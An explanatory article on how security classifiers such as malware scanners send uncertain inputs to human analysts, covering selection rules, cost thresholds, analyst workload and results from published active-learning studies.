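# Analyst review of uncertain inputs in security classifiers: active learning, its workload and what it shows attackers

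## How a security classifier hands doubtful inputs to analysts

A security classifier is a model, used in products such as malware scanners, spam filters and fraud detectors, that scores how likely an input such as a file, email or payment is to be malicious. Most inputs score so high or so low that software can block or allow them automatically. Many organisations employ human analysts to judge the doubtful ones, and the analysts' verdicts become training data for the next version of the classifier. The idea comes from machine learning research outside security, where labelling a doubtful example often improved a model more than labelling an obvious one. It is harder to apply in security because some of the people supplying the inputs want the classifier to fail.

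### Scores, thresholds and the boundary

A simple classifier turns each input into a list of features, such as which software libraries a file loads and who signed it. It multiplies each feature by a weight learned from past examples and adds up the results to get a score. An operator picks a threshold, and the software blocks whatever scores above it. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict changes from allow to block.

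The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) reports that its malware detector, before any human help, caught 72% of malware at a 0.5% false positive rate.

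A classifier with two thresholds can produce three outcomes. SpamBayes, a spam filter that Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) studied in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, compares each message's score with two thresholds and labels the message spam, ham (ordinary mail) or unsure. The unsure range is an example of a review band, the range of scores within which an input may be sent to an analyst. A score in the band reflects the model's uncertainty and is only weak evidence about the input itself. If the model confidently scores a malicious file as harmless, the file falls outside the band and no analyst will see it.

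Attackers try to produce such files. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong; here it is usually a malicious input altered so that the classifier allows it. Researchers often build these by computing gradients, which show how each small change to an input would move the score and which normally require access to the model's internals. Real cases seem cruder. Huang and colleagues describe spammers disguising the words that give a message away or padding it with innocent ones. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues published screenshots of 100 "evasive" phishing pages alongside their study, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an observation by Apruzzese and co-authors that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker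 using gradients to evade a detector. Successful intruders do not publish their methods, which weakens any conclusion drawn from this lack of evidence, but defenders should expect many simple edits.

A classifier can become less accurate over time even if no one alters inputs to evade it specifically. This happens through concept drift, a change in the inputs or in what marks them as malicious. Malware drifts quickly because its writers keep changing it, and reliable labels take time to arrive. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. In their own data, among files that antivirus products had scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost five or more. Early automatic labels therefore err mostly by marking new malware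 as harmless. An expert who examines a file on the first day can supply a label that would otherwise arrive weeks later.

### The review cycle

The work runs in a loop:

1. The classifier scores each incoming input.
2. Software compares the score with the thresholds and either decides the case or holds the input until someone has looked at it. Some services hold nothing. They allow a doubtful input at once and review it afterwards, in which case the review protects only later users.
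3. A selection rule picks inputs from the review band. Those waiting for an analyst's verdict form the review queue, and the number that analysts can examine in a given period is the review budget. When the band fills faster than the budget can empty it, software has to apply some default to the rest.
4. An analyst examines the input, which for malware can mean running it in an isolated machine or reading its code.
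5. The verdict becomes a label, stored with the input.
6. Engineers retrain the classifier on the older data together with the new labels.
7. The new model replaces the old one. The boundary has now moved, so an input that fell in the band last week may fall outside it today.

In active learning, a system selects which unlabelled inputs a person should label next, then trains on those labels. The best-known selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the inputs for which the model's predictions are least certain.

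Miller and colleagues built a complete system for classifying files, sending some to a reviewer and retraining on the results. They ran it on 1.1 million distinct files submitted between January 2012 and June 2014 to VirusTotal, a website that scans each file with dozens of antivirus products. The system retrained weekly. It accepted the antivirus products' verdict where they agreed that a file was malicious. Among the files they had not detected, it automatically relabelled as malicious any that its current model scored above a high threshold. It then sent the reviewer the highest-scoring files below that threshold, as many as the review budget allowed, and labelled the rest harmless. Because the few expert labels would otherwise have little effect among so many automatic ones, the training procedure gave 10 times the weight to each file that the reviewer had called harmless.

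At the same 0.5% false positive rate, ten reviews a day raised detection from 72% to 77%, and 80 a day raised it to 89%. The researchers simulated the analyst by revealing the label that antivirus products had settled on at least eight months after a file first appeared. When they made the simulated analyst miss 10% of the malicious files and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones, detection at 80 reviews a day fell to 82%. The experiment is good evidence that a few timely, accurate labels greatly improve detection, but it doesn't show that tired people working through a queue can produce such labels.

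Research has often been most casual about step 4. *End-to-End Active Learning for Computer Security Experts* (2018) criticizes studies because they tend to treat annotators as oracles who supply the true label, and presents a labelling system designed together with its user interface. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023) had human experts label anomalies in outbound email, recorded their confidence in each label, and examined how far they agreed with one another. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), by Miller, Hu and colleagues (a different Miller, at Pennsylvania State University), points out that an expert who cannot classify an input with confidence may reject it, which keeps it out of the training data. Analysts cannot do this if the labelling form offers only "malicious" and "harmless".

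### Settling a case and teaching the model

An analyst's review can both decide the current case, such as whether a customer gets a file, and train the classifier to handle later inputs better. The distinction between these two uses dates back to the introduction of uncertainty sampling.

*A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) describes a way to sort news stories into categories without paying people to read hundreds of thousands of them. Random sampling works poorly for rare categories because if one text in 1,000 belongs to the category, a sample of 500 will usually contain no members. Lewis and Gale's procedure starts with a crude classifier, has a person label the few texts whose estimated probability of belonging is nearest 0.5, retrains the classifier, and repeats. They tested it on 319,463 Associated Press headlines, using keywords the news agency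 had already attached in place of a person's labels. Each of the ten categories covered between 0.07% and 0.5% of the headlines, and the procedure started from three known members and added four labels at a time. It needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same effectiveness.

Lewis and Gale compared uncertainty sampling with relevance sampling, in which people label the texts most likely to belong to the category. They thought relevance sampling was sensible for a user who cares more about seeing relevant texts than about how good the final classifier is. It trained the classifier less well, partly because it tends to pick near-duplicates of texts the classifier already recognises.

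Security systems also differ in whether they use review to decide cases or to train the model. In what Miller and colleagues call a weak detector design, a lightweight filter clears some inputs as harmless, and the system calls an input malicious only after a resource-intensive examination. One such system, MAST, detected 95% of Android malware while examining 13% of the harmless apps. In Miller and colleagues' own system, the reviewer labels a small selection of files to train the model, and the retrained model decides the rest.

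By their account, Nissim and colleagues devised two selection strategies that put more malicious files before the reviewer than uncertainty sampling did, but neither improved automated detection. An analyst team would have reason to prefer those strategies if it were judged by the malware it finds, but not if it were judged by next month's model. The account comes from authors with a rival method, and the Nissim experiments shuffled their files into ten artificial "days", so they could not show what happens when a new attack arrives. Even so, the number of malicious files found in the queue is a poor measure of how much the model has learned.

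### When an adversary supplies the inputs

Researchers applied the method to security with few changes, even though the Associated Press headlines it had been used on were not written to influence which headlines got labelled. *ALADIN*, a system presented at a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments, combined uncertainty with a search for rare classes to choose network traffic for an expert to label.

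Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) made this change of assumption a research question of its own in *Adversarial Active Learning*, which examines what happens to active learning when an adversary supplies some of the unlabelled data. They called it an open-problem paper and argued that security needs active learning more than other fields do, because attackers keep trying to evade detection and so keep creating a need for fresh labels. But they also argued that active learning rests on assumptions of its own that an attacker can exploit, and that it worsens some known weaknesses of machine learning. The group, mostly at Berkeley, also proposed a software testbed for studying the problem.

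Miller, Hu and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration that used a toy classifier with two features. The adversary added points to the unlabelled pool near the current decision boundary, where uncertainty sampling would look, and chose each point to do the most damage once labelled. The critics considered this set-up unrealistic because the attacker knew the classifier exactly after every round of labelling and knew the true distribution of the data, which even an insider would not. The attack also seemed to depend on the labeller making mistakes. These objections are fair, but in the critics' own experiments planted inputs still slowed the classifier's learning, even with a labeller who made no such mistakes.

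A review queue creates three kinds of exposure, and only one helps the defender, by letting analysts see attacks. If an attacker alters a file enough to move its score only part of the way towards "harmless", the score may fall in the review band, where an analyst could recognise the attack. Miller, Hu and colleagues observe that when a human's decision about an input differs from the machine's, and the two can be compared, the attack becomes a chance to correct the machine. That chance arises only if the file scores inside the band and the selection rule then picks it.

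Attackers can learn where the boundary lies by probing, which means submitting inputs to a classifier to learn from its answers. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) explain in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* that these answers form a labelled training set, which an attacker can use to build a substitute model and study its weaknesses. A review band can reveal more, because submitters who can tell that the system has held an input know that its score fell between the two thresholds. An answer of "allowed" or "blocked" would not have told them this.

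The third exposure is poisoning, in which an attacker supplies inputs meant to enter the training data and change the model in the attacker's favour. When a selection rule favours doubtful inputs, an attacker can design inputs to be selected. *Double-Cross Attacks*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, describes inputs that are also designed to mislead the person who labels them. Measures against one exposure may not help with another. For example, a service that tells submitters nothing is harder to probe, but an attacker's file can still enter its queue and then the training data for its next model.

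### An invented service for the calculations

The calculations in later sections use one invented file-scanning service. Its figures are illustrative, picked for easy arithmetic, and describe no real company.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Files received | 100,000 a day |
| Malicious files among them | 1,000 a day |
| Malicious files altered to evade detection | 200 a day |
| Files scoring in the review band | 1,000 a day |
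| Files that analysts review | 80 a day |
| Time for one review | 15 minutes |

The 200 altered files are part of the 1,000 malicious ones. Eighty reviews take 20 hours, a full day's work for two and a half analysts. Reviewing all 1,000 files in the band would take 250 hours, so 920 go unreviewed every day. Choosing the 80 at random from all incoming files would be nearly useless for finding evasion, because the analysts would see an altered file only about once in six days. They also could not check every alarm. At a 0.5% false positive rate, the classifier would wrongly flag 495 of the 99,000 harmless files each day, about six times what the team can examine.

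The budget of 80 is the same as in the VirusTotal experiment, but its results do not transfer to this service. The researchers' sample averaged about 1,200 distinct files a day, so their simulated reviewer saw roughly one file in 15, while the analysts here see one in 1,250. The table also does not show how many of the 200 altered files score inside the band, which depends on how the attackers altered them and where the operator has set the band's edges.

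## Choosing which inputs analysts review

Each day the invented file-scanning service receives 1,000 files that score in its review band, and its analysts can examine 80 of them. A selection rule determines which 80. Most rules use p, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a file is malicious, but they differ in which values of p they prioritize for a fifteen-minute review. A few rules ignore p and measure how unusual the file is.

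### Three formulas for uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling comes in three common versions, which Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, set out side by side for malware detectors:

- *Least confidence* gives each file the score 1 − max(p, 1 − p). This is the classifier's own estimate of the chance that its likelier verdict is wrong, and analysts get the files with the highest scores.
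- *Margin* is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest classes. When the only classes are "malicious" and "harmless", it equals |2p − 1|, and analysts get the files with the lowest scores.
- *Entropy*, a measure of unpredictability from information theory, equals −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Analysts get the files with the highest scores.

With two classes, the three formulas always rank files in the same order. If d is the distance |p − 0.5|, the larger of p and 1 − p is 0.5 + d, so the least-confidence score is 0.5 − d and the margin is 2d. Entropy has the same value at p and 1 − p, and its slope, log((1 − p)/p), is positive below one half and negative above it, so entropy depends only on d and falls as d grows. All three rules therefore choose the files with the smallest d.

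Five files show the agreement:

| Probability malicious | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.194 |
| 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.701 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.993 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.194 |

With a budget of two reviews, every version picks 0.48 first and 0.55 second.

The choice of formula matters once the classifier has more than two classes, such as harmless, ransomware and spyware. Suppose one file has probabilities of 0.50 for harmless, 0.50 for ransomware and 0 for spyware, and another has 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Margin sampling selects the first file because its two leading classes are tied, while least confidence and entropy select the second.

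All three formulas centre on p = 0.5, whatever threshold the operator uses. Minnei and colleagues describe the selected files as those closest to the decision boundary, which is true only if the threshold is 0.5. A service that blocks everything above 0.09 would have to rank files by |p − 0.09| to collect labels near its boundary.

### Other grounds for picking a file

The high-score rule sends analysts the files with the highest p below the cutoff for automatic blocking. With a cutoff of 0.95, software blocks the file at 0.97 and the rule picks the files at 0.81 and 0.55. The VirusTotal reviewer study used this rule. If the probabilities are right, the two picks contain 1.36 malicious files on average, compared with 1.03 for uncertainty sampling's two picks. The extra finds tend to be malware to which the classifier already gives a fairly high p.

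Neither rule would select the file at 0.03 for review while higher-ranked files remained. If an attacker has successfully altered that file, finding it requires a rule that uses something other than p.

One way to choose inputs for review is to pick the most anomalous. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Stokes and colleagues, 2021) studies intruders who misuse programs that come with Windows, such as its certificate manager, to download or unpack malicious files. Its classifier first assigns each command to a class c, such as "harmless" or "malicious use of the certificate manager". A simple statistical model of that class then calculates an anomaly score, the sum of −log P(feature | c) over the command's features. Features that are rare within the class raise the score, even when the classifier is confident. Choosing by anomaly can therefore find new kinds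 of attack, but it will also select administrators' unusual but harmless scripts. It misses malicious commands built from features that are common in harmless ones.

Other rules measure distance in a learned representation. A neural network converts each file into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar files similar lists, so the distance between two lists is a rough measure of how alike the files are. CADE, a system from 2021, learns from pairs of files to place members of the same malware family (a group of related malicious programs) close together and files from different families far apart. A new file far from every known family is then a candidate for review. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, found that this worked badly on a realistic mix of apps, most of them harmless. In their illustration, about half the apps from a new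 malware family landed in or near the region of harmless apps.

Chen and colleagues changed the training to reflect that two malicious apps have something in common even when they come from different families. Training penalises any distance between two malicious apps from the same family. For two harmless apps, or two malicious apps from different families, it penalises only the distance beyond a fixed margin m. It also penalises placing a malicious app and a harmless one less than 2m apart.

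To score a new app, their system treats the classifier's predicted label as if it were correct, finds the app's nearest neighbours among the training apps, and adds up three quantities:

1. the average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours with the same label
2. the average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours with the opposite label
3. a constant times −log max(p, 1 − p), which on its own ranks apps exactly as least confidence does

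Analysts review the apps with the highest totals, called the pseudo loss. Suppose m is 0.5 and the classifier calls an app harmless. If the app has harmless neighbours at distance 0.3 and malicious ones at 0.4, the first two quantities come to 0 + 0.6. If all its neighbours are harmless but lie 1.3 away, they come to 0.8 + 0. The rule therefore finds apps with conflicting neighbours and apps with no near neighbours. An app whose neighbours are all harmless and only 0.3 away scores zero for both quantities, so the rule would miss malware altered so thoroughly that it sits among ordinary apps.

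Transcendent, another system for dealing with concept drift, uses conformal evaluation. It measures how badly a new file fits a class and compares the result with files already known to belong there. The share of known members that fit as badly or worse is the file's credibility as a member of that class. If the classifier calls a file harmless and only 2 of 100 known harmless files fit as badly or worse, its credibility is 0.02, even if p was close to zero. A second number, confidence, is high when the file fits the other class poorly. These measures can flag an unfamiliar file even when the classifier's score is close to zero or one, but a malicious file that closely resembles familiar harmless ones has high credibility as a harmless file. Transcendent uses the measures to withhold doubtful verdicts, and Chen and colleagues had to adapt them to pick files for labelling.

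Random selection has no such systematic gap. It is as likely to choose the file at 0.03 as the file at 0.48, and it is the only rule here that gives an unbiased estimate of how much malware the classifier allows. However, it finds malware slowly. With ten random reviews a day, the invented service's analysts would see an altered file about once every 50 days.

### When a review pays for itself

For a review meant to settle a case, the cost of each possible outcome determines which files are worth the analyst's time. The calculation is known as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked out when a character-recognition machine should decline to decide. Suppose that allowing a malicious file costs 500, blocking a harmless one costs 50, and a review costs 15 and always gives the right answer. The expected costs for a file with probability p are:

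| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow automatically | 500p |
| Block automatically | 50(1 − p) |
| Review | 15 |

Without analysts, the service should block once 50(1 − p) falls below 500p, which happens when p exceeds 50/550, or about 0.09. The threshold would be 0.5 if a miss and a wrong block cost the same, but here a miss costs ten times as much, so the service should block many files that are probably harmless.

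When review is an option, it is the best choice for inputs in a band around that threshold. Review has a lower expected cost than allowing when 15 is less than 500p, or above p = 0.03, and a lower expected cost than blocking when 15 is less than 50(1 − p), or below p = 0.70. In general, the lower edge of the band is the review cost divided by the miss cost, and the upper edge is 1 minus the review cost divided by the wrong-block cost. The band disappears once a review costs more than about 45, because allowing or blocking without review then has a lower expected cost even at p = 0.09.

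For the five files, the rule gives these savings:

| Probability malicious | Cheaper automatic action | Its expected cost | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Block | 1.50 | −13.50 |
| 0.81 | Block | 9.50 | −5.50 |
| 0.55 | Block | 22.50 | 7.50 |
| 0.48 | Block | 26.00 | 11.00 |
| 0.03 | Allow | 15.00 | 0 |

With a budget of two, Chow's rule picks the same files as uncertainty sampling, but only because none of the five files is close to 0.09. Chow's rule would rank a sixth file at 0.10 first, with a saving of 30, while uncertainty sampling would rank it behind the file at 0.81. Savings also fall faster below 0.09 than above it, so reviewing a file at 0.05 saves 10, the same as reviewing one at 0.50.

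On these costs the high-score rule looks wasteful, since the first review goes to a file that the service should have blocked without one. The rule makes more sense where a contract or company policy forbids automatic blocking below 0.95. Software then has to allow every unreviewed file below that cutoff, and a review saves 500p − 15. That amount rises with p, so the highest-scoring files should go first. An operator therefore needs to know what happens to unreviewed files in order to rank the queue sensibly.

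Analysts' mistakes narrow the band of p in which review is worthwhile. With the error rates of the VirusTotal study's fallible reviewer (10% of malicious files missed, 5% of harmless ones flagged), a review here has an expected cost of 17.5 + 47.5p and is worthwhile only when p is between about 0.04 and 0.33. None of the five files still qualifies. The calculation also depends on p being an accurate probability, and concept drift can make it inaccurate.

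### Cases worth settling and cases worth learning from

Chow's rule accounts for the benefit of an analyst's verdict on the current file, but not for how much training on that label would improve the next model. These two benefits can differ greatly.

Allowing a file that scores 0.02 has an expected cost of 10, so a review that costs 15 isn't worthwhile just to decide that case. But the file, if malicious, might be the first of a new family, and its label might let the retrained model catch 50 later members. The expected saving would then be 0.02 × 50 × 500, or 500. By contrast, forty similar installers from one software publisher might each score 0.10. Under Chow's rule, each review is worth 30, but after the first few labels the model would learn little from the rest.

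Nobody can know how much a label will improve the classifier before an analyst supplies it, so uncertainty sampling uses p's distance from one half as a rough substitute. One of the rules that Minnei and colleagues tested estimates the improvement directly. For each candidate file, it retrains the classifier once with the file labeled malicious and once with it labeled harmless, measures how much each version improves, and averages the two results, weighted according to p. With a linear classifier and labels for 1% of incoming Android apps, this rule led to a detection rate of 77.9%, against 76.0% for uncertainty sampling. The researchers left it out of their larger Windows test because it was too slow.

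McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, distinguish active learning from rejection, which sends a file for manual inspection because the classifier would probably get it wrong. They note that a method for one can also be used for the other, and they built a detector with a single queue for both. It learns by trial and error to call an app harmless, call it malicious or reject it, and it can then retrain on the apps it rejected. The training rewards weight the penalty for rejecting an app it would have classified correctly 100 times as heavily as the credit for rejecting one it would have got wrong. When it combined rejection with retraining, the detector beat conventional classifiers by an average of 10.06 on a measure that averages accuracy over successive periods, but the gain varied by plus or minus 10.81 between settings, so an operator could not rely on it.

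### How the rules have performed in tests

Chen and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on about 320,000 Android apps from 2012 to 2018, 90% of them harmless. They trained a classifier on the 2012 apps and tuned it on the first half of 2013. Each month after that, they picked apps for labelling, updated the classifier and tested it on the following month's apps. As in the VirusTotal study, they used later antivirus labels in place of an analyst's.

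Without updates, the classifier allowed 38% of malicious apps on average. With 200 labels a month, roughly 5% of the incoming apps, the best earlier active-learning method reduced this miss rate to 14%, and Chen and colleagues' method reduced it to 9%. Their method also had a lower false positive rate, at 0.48% against 0.86%. The best earlier method was plain uncertainty sampling with a linear classifier, so monthly labels chosen by the simplest rule account for 24 of the 29 percentage points of improvement.

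The other five points are harder to attribute to better selection, because Chen and colleagues also used a different kind of classifier, continued training the previous month's model instead of starting afresh as the earlier methods did, and assumed that the analyst would name each malicious app's family. Their lead shrank to less than two points with 50 labels a month. On a second set of apps, from 2019 to 2021, the lead was much larger, but their method missed about 28% of malicious apps with either 50 or 200 labels a month.

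Retraining with labels for a tenth of new files can work almost as well as labelling them all. In March 2026, Minnei and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Android apps and 1.5 million Windows programs. They also tested never retraining and retraining with a label for every new file, and fixed the false positive rate at 1%. On the Windows files, detection averaged 56.6% with no retraining and 86.7% with every label. Entropy sampling reached 85.5% with a tenth of the labels. On the Android apps, a linear classifier reached 82.3% with a tenth of the labels and 82.2% with all of them. A random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, reached 79.3% with a tenth and 83.1% with all. The paper's Android training apps date from 2017–2021 and its test apps from 2020–2022. If both date ranges are correct, the detector trained on some apps newer than those in its first tests,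 which would inflate the Android results.

With smaller budgets the choice of rule made a large difference, and uncertainty sampling was sometimes the wrong choice. The Windows detection rates were:

| Selection rule | 1% labelled | 2% labelled | 5% labelled | 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.0% | 72.4% | 75.1% | 79.0% |
| Entropy | 59.4% | 63.0% | 78.2% | 85.5% |
| CoreSet | 55.7% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 73.2% |
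| BADGE | 69.0% | 73.5% | 79.6% | 84.8% |

Random selection clearly beat entropy sampling at budgets of 1% and 2%. A small batch of the most uncertain files can be unrepresentative, for instance because it contains many variants of the same confusing file. BADGE guards against this by estimating how training on each file would change the model and picking files whose effects differ from one another. The estimated change is larger for files the model is unsure of. CoreSet repeatedly picks the file farthest from everything already chosen. At the two smallest budgets, retraining on its selections left the detector slightly worse than not retraining.

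Small differences between rules in this study are weak evidence that one rule is better. Least confidence, margin and entropy must rank files identically when there are two classes, yet with the random forest and a 1% budget on Android they produced detection rates of 72.3%, 69.5% and 72.5%. The likely reasons are tied scores and chance variation in training. A three-point gap between any other two rules in that setting could also be accidental.

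It is also unclear how to apply a percentage to another service. A tenth of the invented service's intake is 10,000 files a day, which would take 2,500 hours to review. A tenth of each quarterly Android batch was only about 1,400 apps, which the service's analysts could review in 17 days. The study did not separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of their share of the intake. If the number matters more, 80 reviews a day may be plenty.

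CoreSet's poor results fit a finding by Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) in *SEED*. They first had their system pick the apps farthest from its labelled examples. Most of the picks were harmless, and retraining on them biased the classifier and made it worse on new data. They suggest that most of the strangest files in any month are harmless because harmless software also changes over time and vastly outnumbers malware. They switched to picking the *closest* apps, choosing half the budget by distance from known harmless examples and half by distance from known malicious ones. Distance has worked better when combined with other signals or used with a different representation, so the finding is evidence against picking outliers by default, not against measuring distance.

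*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) combines uncertainty with distance in a score that adds three terms, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: a margin term, a low-confidence term and the distance to the nearest labelled app. With two classes, the margin is 2p − 1, where p is the top probability, so the margin and confidence terms are identical after rescaling and the score counts uncertainty twice.

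They tested the signals separately and together with 400 labels a month, using the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged files that are malicious. On Chen and colleagues' 2012–2018 apps, random selection scored 79.9%, margin alone 92.3%, distance alone 92.1% and the combination 93.0%. On LAMDA, a collection that runs from 2013 to 2025, the scores were 36.1%, 75.7%, 75.3% and 77.0%. Either signal alone gave nearly all the improvement over random selection, and combining them added about a point. Conformal credibility did poorly as a selection rule in the same paper. With 200 labels a month on the 2012–2018 apps, it scored 78.2%, against 87.9% for uncertainty sampling with a linear classifier. An earlier comparison on Windows malware, which Chen and colleagues cite, had found conformal scores about as good as uncertainty.

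The newer studies also cast doubt on how far Chen and colleagues' results extend. When Haque and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' method on LAMDA, its F1 score was 43.0%, against 77.7% for the full CITADEL system, which also learns from unlabelled apps. This comparison calls for some caution, because Chen and colleagues' method and two ordinary classifiers with uncertainty sampling all flagged about 90% of harmless apps. So many false alarms suggest a problem with how the methods were set up for LAMDA, and not only with the apps they selected. LAMDA's last years also contain very little malware (794 malicious apps against 47,633 harmless ones in 2024), which makes the monthly scores unstable.

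Amalapuram and colleagues identified a more specific weakness in Chen and colleagues' training method, which needs a label for every app in the starting collection. When only some of those apps had labels, the method's score on unseen malware fell from 0.795 to 0.613 on a Windows collection and from 0.879 to 0.780 on an Android one. The score summarises how well the detector ranks malicious files above harmless ones over successive months. SEED, with labels for 20% of the starting data, scored 0.810 on the Windows collection and 0.855 on the Android one. For an organisation with few labelled files, that result matters more than the five-point lead in the original study.

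Of these groups, only Ongun and colleagues included a security analyst in the active-learning process. They first simulated the process on 1,987 commands that experts had already labelled, starting with ten labels and adding five each round. After ten rounds, alternating between the most uncertain and the most anomalous commands of each class gave an average F1 score of 0.85. Random selection gave 0.80, anomaly alone 0.78 and uncertainty alone 0.76. Results for uncertainty alone also varied far more from run to run, which is a drawback for a team that gets only one run. This test favoured random selection, though, because more than three-quarters of the labelled commands were malicious.

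They then trained the classifier on all 1,987 commands and applied it to 10,522 that existing detection rules had singled out. In each of three rounds, an analyst labelled the 25 most uncertain commands and the 25 most anomalous ones. When the classifier called an uncertain command malicious, the analyst agreed 60% of the time in the first round, 77% in the second and 82% in the third. For anomalous commands, the figures were 56%, 50% and 65%. The classifier seems to have improved faster on the uncertain commands, while still often misjudging the anomalous ones. The trial shows that a mixed queue is workable. However, it had only one analyst, three rounds and no second analyst labelling randomly chosen commands for comparison, so it cannot show that the mixed queue improved the classifier more than another queue would have.

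## Setting the analysts' workload

The invented file-scanning service reviews 80 files a day at 15 minutes each, which takes 20 hours. Files arrive at weekends too, so the team needs 140 hours of reviewing a week. If each analyst reviews for 30 hours a week and spends the rest on training, handovers and breaks, the service needs 4.7 analysts, or just over five if each is away for a tenth of the year. Losing an eight-hour shift cuts the number of files the team can review that day from 80 to 48.

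The time per review matters as much as the number of reviews, and published figures for it vary widely. In *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity*, analysts at a financial company took about 10.6 minutes to label 20 emails, but they saw only subject lines, attachment names and details about the sender. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 30 minutes for six real alarms to analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks. An earlier study they cite recorded a median of 10 minutes per alert, with analysts talking through their reasoning. Davison (2026), in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, reports that a survey for Prophet Security, which sells AI for this work, put the average investigation at about 75 minutes.

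| Task | Minutes per case | Cases in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling emails from limited details | 0.5 | about 2,300 |
| Judging SOC alarms in a timed exercise | 5 | 240 |
| Judging SOC alerts while thinking aloud | 10 | 120 |
| Reviewing a file at the invented service | 15 | 80 |
| Full investigation, by a vendor's survey | 75 | 16 |

These tasks differ too much for any of the figures to serve as a standard. A service has to time its own reviews, and should do so on files its selection rule picks, since those are likely to be harder than average.

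### Why later reviews add less

In the VirusTotal experiment by Miller and colleagues, the first ten daily reviews raised detection from 72% to 77%, or half a percentage point per review. The next 70 raised it to 89%, or about 0.17 points per review. At 15 minutes per review, the gain is two points per hour for the first two and a half hours of daily work and 0.7 points per hour after that.

The gains leveled off at around 80 reviews a day, where detection was close to what the system achieved with the eventual correct label for every training file. Returns diminish partly because a working selection rule puts the most useful files first, so each extra review goes to a less useful one. Near-copies in the queue, like the forty installers described earlier, make the decline steeper. Even perfect labels can't cover malware that first appears after the model's last retraining. Retraining more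 often leaves less time for such malware to appear, but in this experiment the benefit began to diminish once the interval was down to about two weeks.

The figure of 80 comes from a sample of roughly 1% of VirusTotal's submissions. Miller and colleagues warn that a larger pool of training data may need more reviews to reach the full benefit, though engineers could also train on only part of the pool.

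How the system used its reviews also mattered. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, and with 80 reviews a day each, the full method detected 17 percentage points more malware than uncertainty sampling did. The full method combined high-score selection with automatic labelling. It labelled the leftover files harmless, so a review could change a training label only by finding a malicious file. Because the gain came from the whole combination, in a setting with plentiful antivirus labels, it doesn't show that high-score selection would beat uncertainty sampling where analysts supply the only labels.

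Reviews also helped the system catch new malware. With 80 reviews a day and a 1% false positive rate, it caught 44% of the 6,873 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected when they first appeared. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it caught 32%. At the 1% setting, however, the system wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless files that no product had detected when they first appeared, so a service that receives many new programs should expect more false alarms than its overall rate suggests.

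### Grouping files and checking them automatically

If many files in the review band are near-copies, one review can settle several of them. Suppose 400 of the invented service's 1,000 band files fall into 20 groups of 20 near-copies, and the other 600 are all different. With 80 reviews and no grouping, analysts would settle 80 files. If they check one file from each group, they settle 400 files with 20 reviews and another 60 with the remaining reviews, for a total of 460. If they check three files from each group, in case the members are less alike than they look, they still settle 420.

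Deciding which files belong in the same group is difficult. Exact copies are easy to find, because software can compute a fingerprint that changes if a single byte changes. But malware writers produce many versions of each program, so useful groups have to include files that are merely similar. Antivirus companies group malware very differently. In Miller and colleagues' data, Symantec's names divided the malware into 3,135 families and McAfee's into 408,646. Broader groups save more reviews, but each mistaken verdict then affects more files. Miller and colleagues left the removal of duplicate reviews to future work, so their 80 reviews a day may include some that grouping would have made unnecessary.

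Automatic second checks can also reduce the number of inputs analysts have to review. A common one is a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that runs a file and records what it does. *On the Effectiveness of Binary Emulation in Malware Classification* (2022) examined a commercial sandbox's results on samples from MalwareBazaar, a site for sharing malware. The sandbox took at least five minutes per sample and classified 5,306 samples, or 8.6%, as benign.

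Machine time costs little compared with analysts' time. Running all 1,000 band files in the sandbox for five minutes each takes 83 hours, which four virtual machines can manage in a day. Suppose that 400 of the files are malicious, and that the sandbox misses 8.6% of them and never flags a harmless file. It would flag 366 files and leave 634 for the analysts, so 80 reviews would cover 13% of the remaining files instead of 8% of the original 1,000. The remaining files would include 34 malicious ones that had already got past two automatic checks.

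That estimate is generous, because files in the review band may include malware altered to look harmless, and some malware hides its malicious behaviour when it detects a sandbox. A service can reasonably classify a file as malware if it behaves maliciously in the sandbox, but a clean result should at most lower the file's place in the queue.

### How accurately real analysts label

In Miller and colleagues' simulation, 80 imperfect reviews a day led to better detection than ten perfect ones (82% against 77%), even though the imperfect reviewer missed 10% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. When the reviewer caught only 80% of malicious files, detection fell by just five percentage points at a 1% false positive rate.

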